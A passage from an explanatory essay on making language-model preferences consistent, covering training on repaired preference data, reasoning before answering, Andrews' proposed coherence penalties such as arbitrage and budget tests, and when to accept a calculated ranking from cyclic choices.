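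Training on the repaired data didn't make the model more consistent when the question was reversed. A model that picks summary A as the better of two should pick B when asked which is worse, but the trained model did so only 60.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. Adding reversed questions to the training data raised the trained model's rate to 87.9%.

The same study had models reason before each answer, without extra training. This reduced the share of sets without a cycle for all ten models tested on summaries. The share fell from 91.0% to 65.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek-V2. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models. The transitivity measure also uses only one order of each pair, so position bias can raise the score. Even so, the result is a reason to compare deliberation with training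 on the same questions.

### Penalties for irrational choices

ELSPR and the method of Liu and colleagues both start from a judge's verdicts. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews instead proposes checking only whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Theorems establish that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some set of probabilities, utility function, or both could have produced them. A developer could generate many choice problems, measure how far the model's answers are from satisfying the axioms, and penalize that distance in training. This requires no known correct answers or human feedback.

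One penalty measures how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In the earlier example, with 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the trader can guarantee 5 cents per dollar of total stakes, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero only if the probabilities are coherent.

Another penalty applies to spending decisions. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and bread costs $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. The penalty is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore 20% of its budget. A third penalty uses choices among investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances to test beliefs and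 preferences together.

Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions and describing the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty also increases if the model's choice changes with the wording. These measures require probabilities, prices or payoffs. For pairwise choices between jokes, a tester could instead use the smallest number of answers that would have to be reversed for all of them to fit one ranking.

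Andrews reports no experiments, so we don't know how the penalties would affect consistency or accuracy. In one study he cites, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on the spending measure, which leaves almost nothing to penalise, but the problems had only two goods. In another, training models to forecast events correctly made their probabilities more consistent, even though the training didn't target consistency. Improving accuracy can therefore improve consistency, but the results of *ELSPR* and *Aligning with Logic* suggest that improving consistency may not improve accuracy.

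A model can also achieve a zero penalty for inconsistency in a useless way, such as by always spending its whole budget on apples. Andrews accepts that the beliefs and utility function behind consistent choices could be arbitrary, and he proposes the penalties only as an addition to other training signals.

### When to accept a calculated ranking

The same objection applies to every repair, since a ranking without cycles can still be wrong, as with a judge that always prefers the longer answer. Averaging can also hide a real conflict, especially if a model ranks differently from one answer to the next. Suppose it ranks three patients for a transplant A, B, C in 55% of its answers and C, B, A in the other 45%. Every method above returns A, B, C, although almost half the answers put C first. The averaged moral rankings in the study by Wasson and colleagues had a similar problem.

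Someone may still need a single ranking when a model's preferences form a cycle. A leaderboard has to list models in some order, and a program that generates ten answers has to show the user one of them. The case for imposing a ranking is strongest when a correct order exists and the cycles come from independent errors, because combining more answers then brings the ranking closer to the correct order. Imposing a ranking is also reasonable when the options in a cycle are nearly equal, since choosing the wrong one does little harm.

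The case for repair by calculation is much weaker for a strong cycle or a consequential choice such as the transplant. The need for a decision justifies using some rule, but it doesn't show that the model prefers the result. The tester can run all the calculations to check how much the result depends on the rule. If they all rank the same option first, the cycles lower down may not matter. If they disagree, as in the four-option example, the tester should publish the cycle alongside the ranking and explain the choice of rule, which ideally was fixed before seeing the answers.

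Calculating a ranking from a model's answers leaves those answers available, so another tester can find the cycle and apply a different rule. Training makes this harder because a model trained to avoid cycles may give consistent answers from the start, and its choices alone would no longer show that there had been a conflict.
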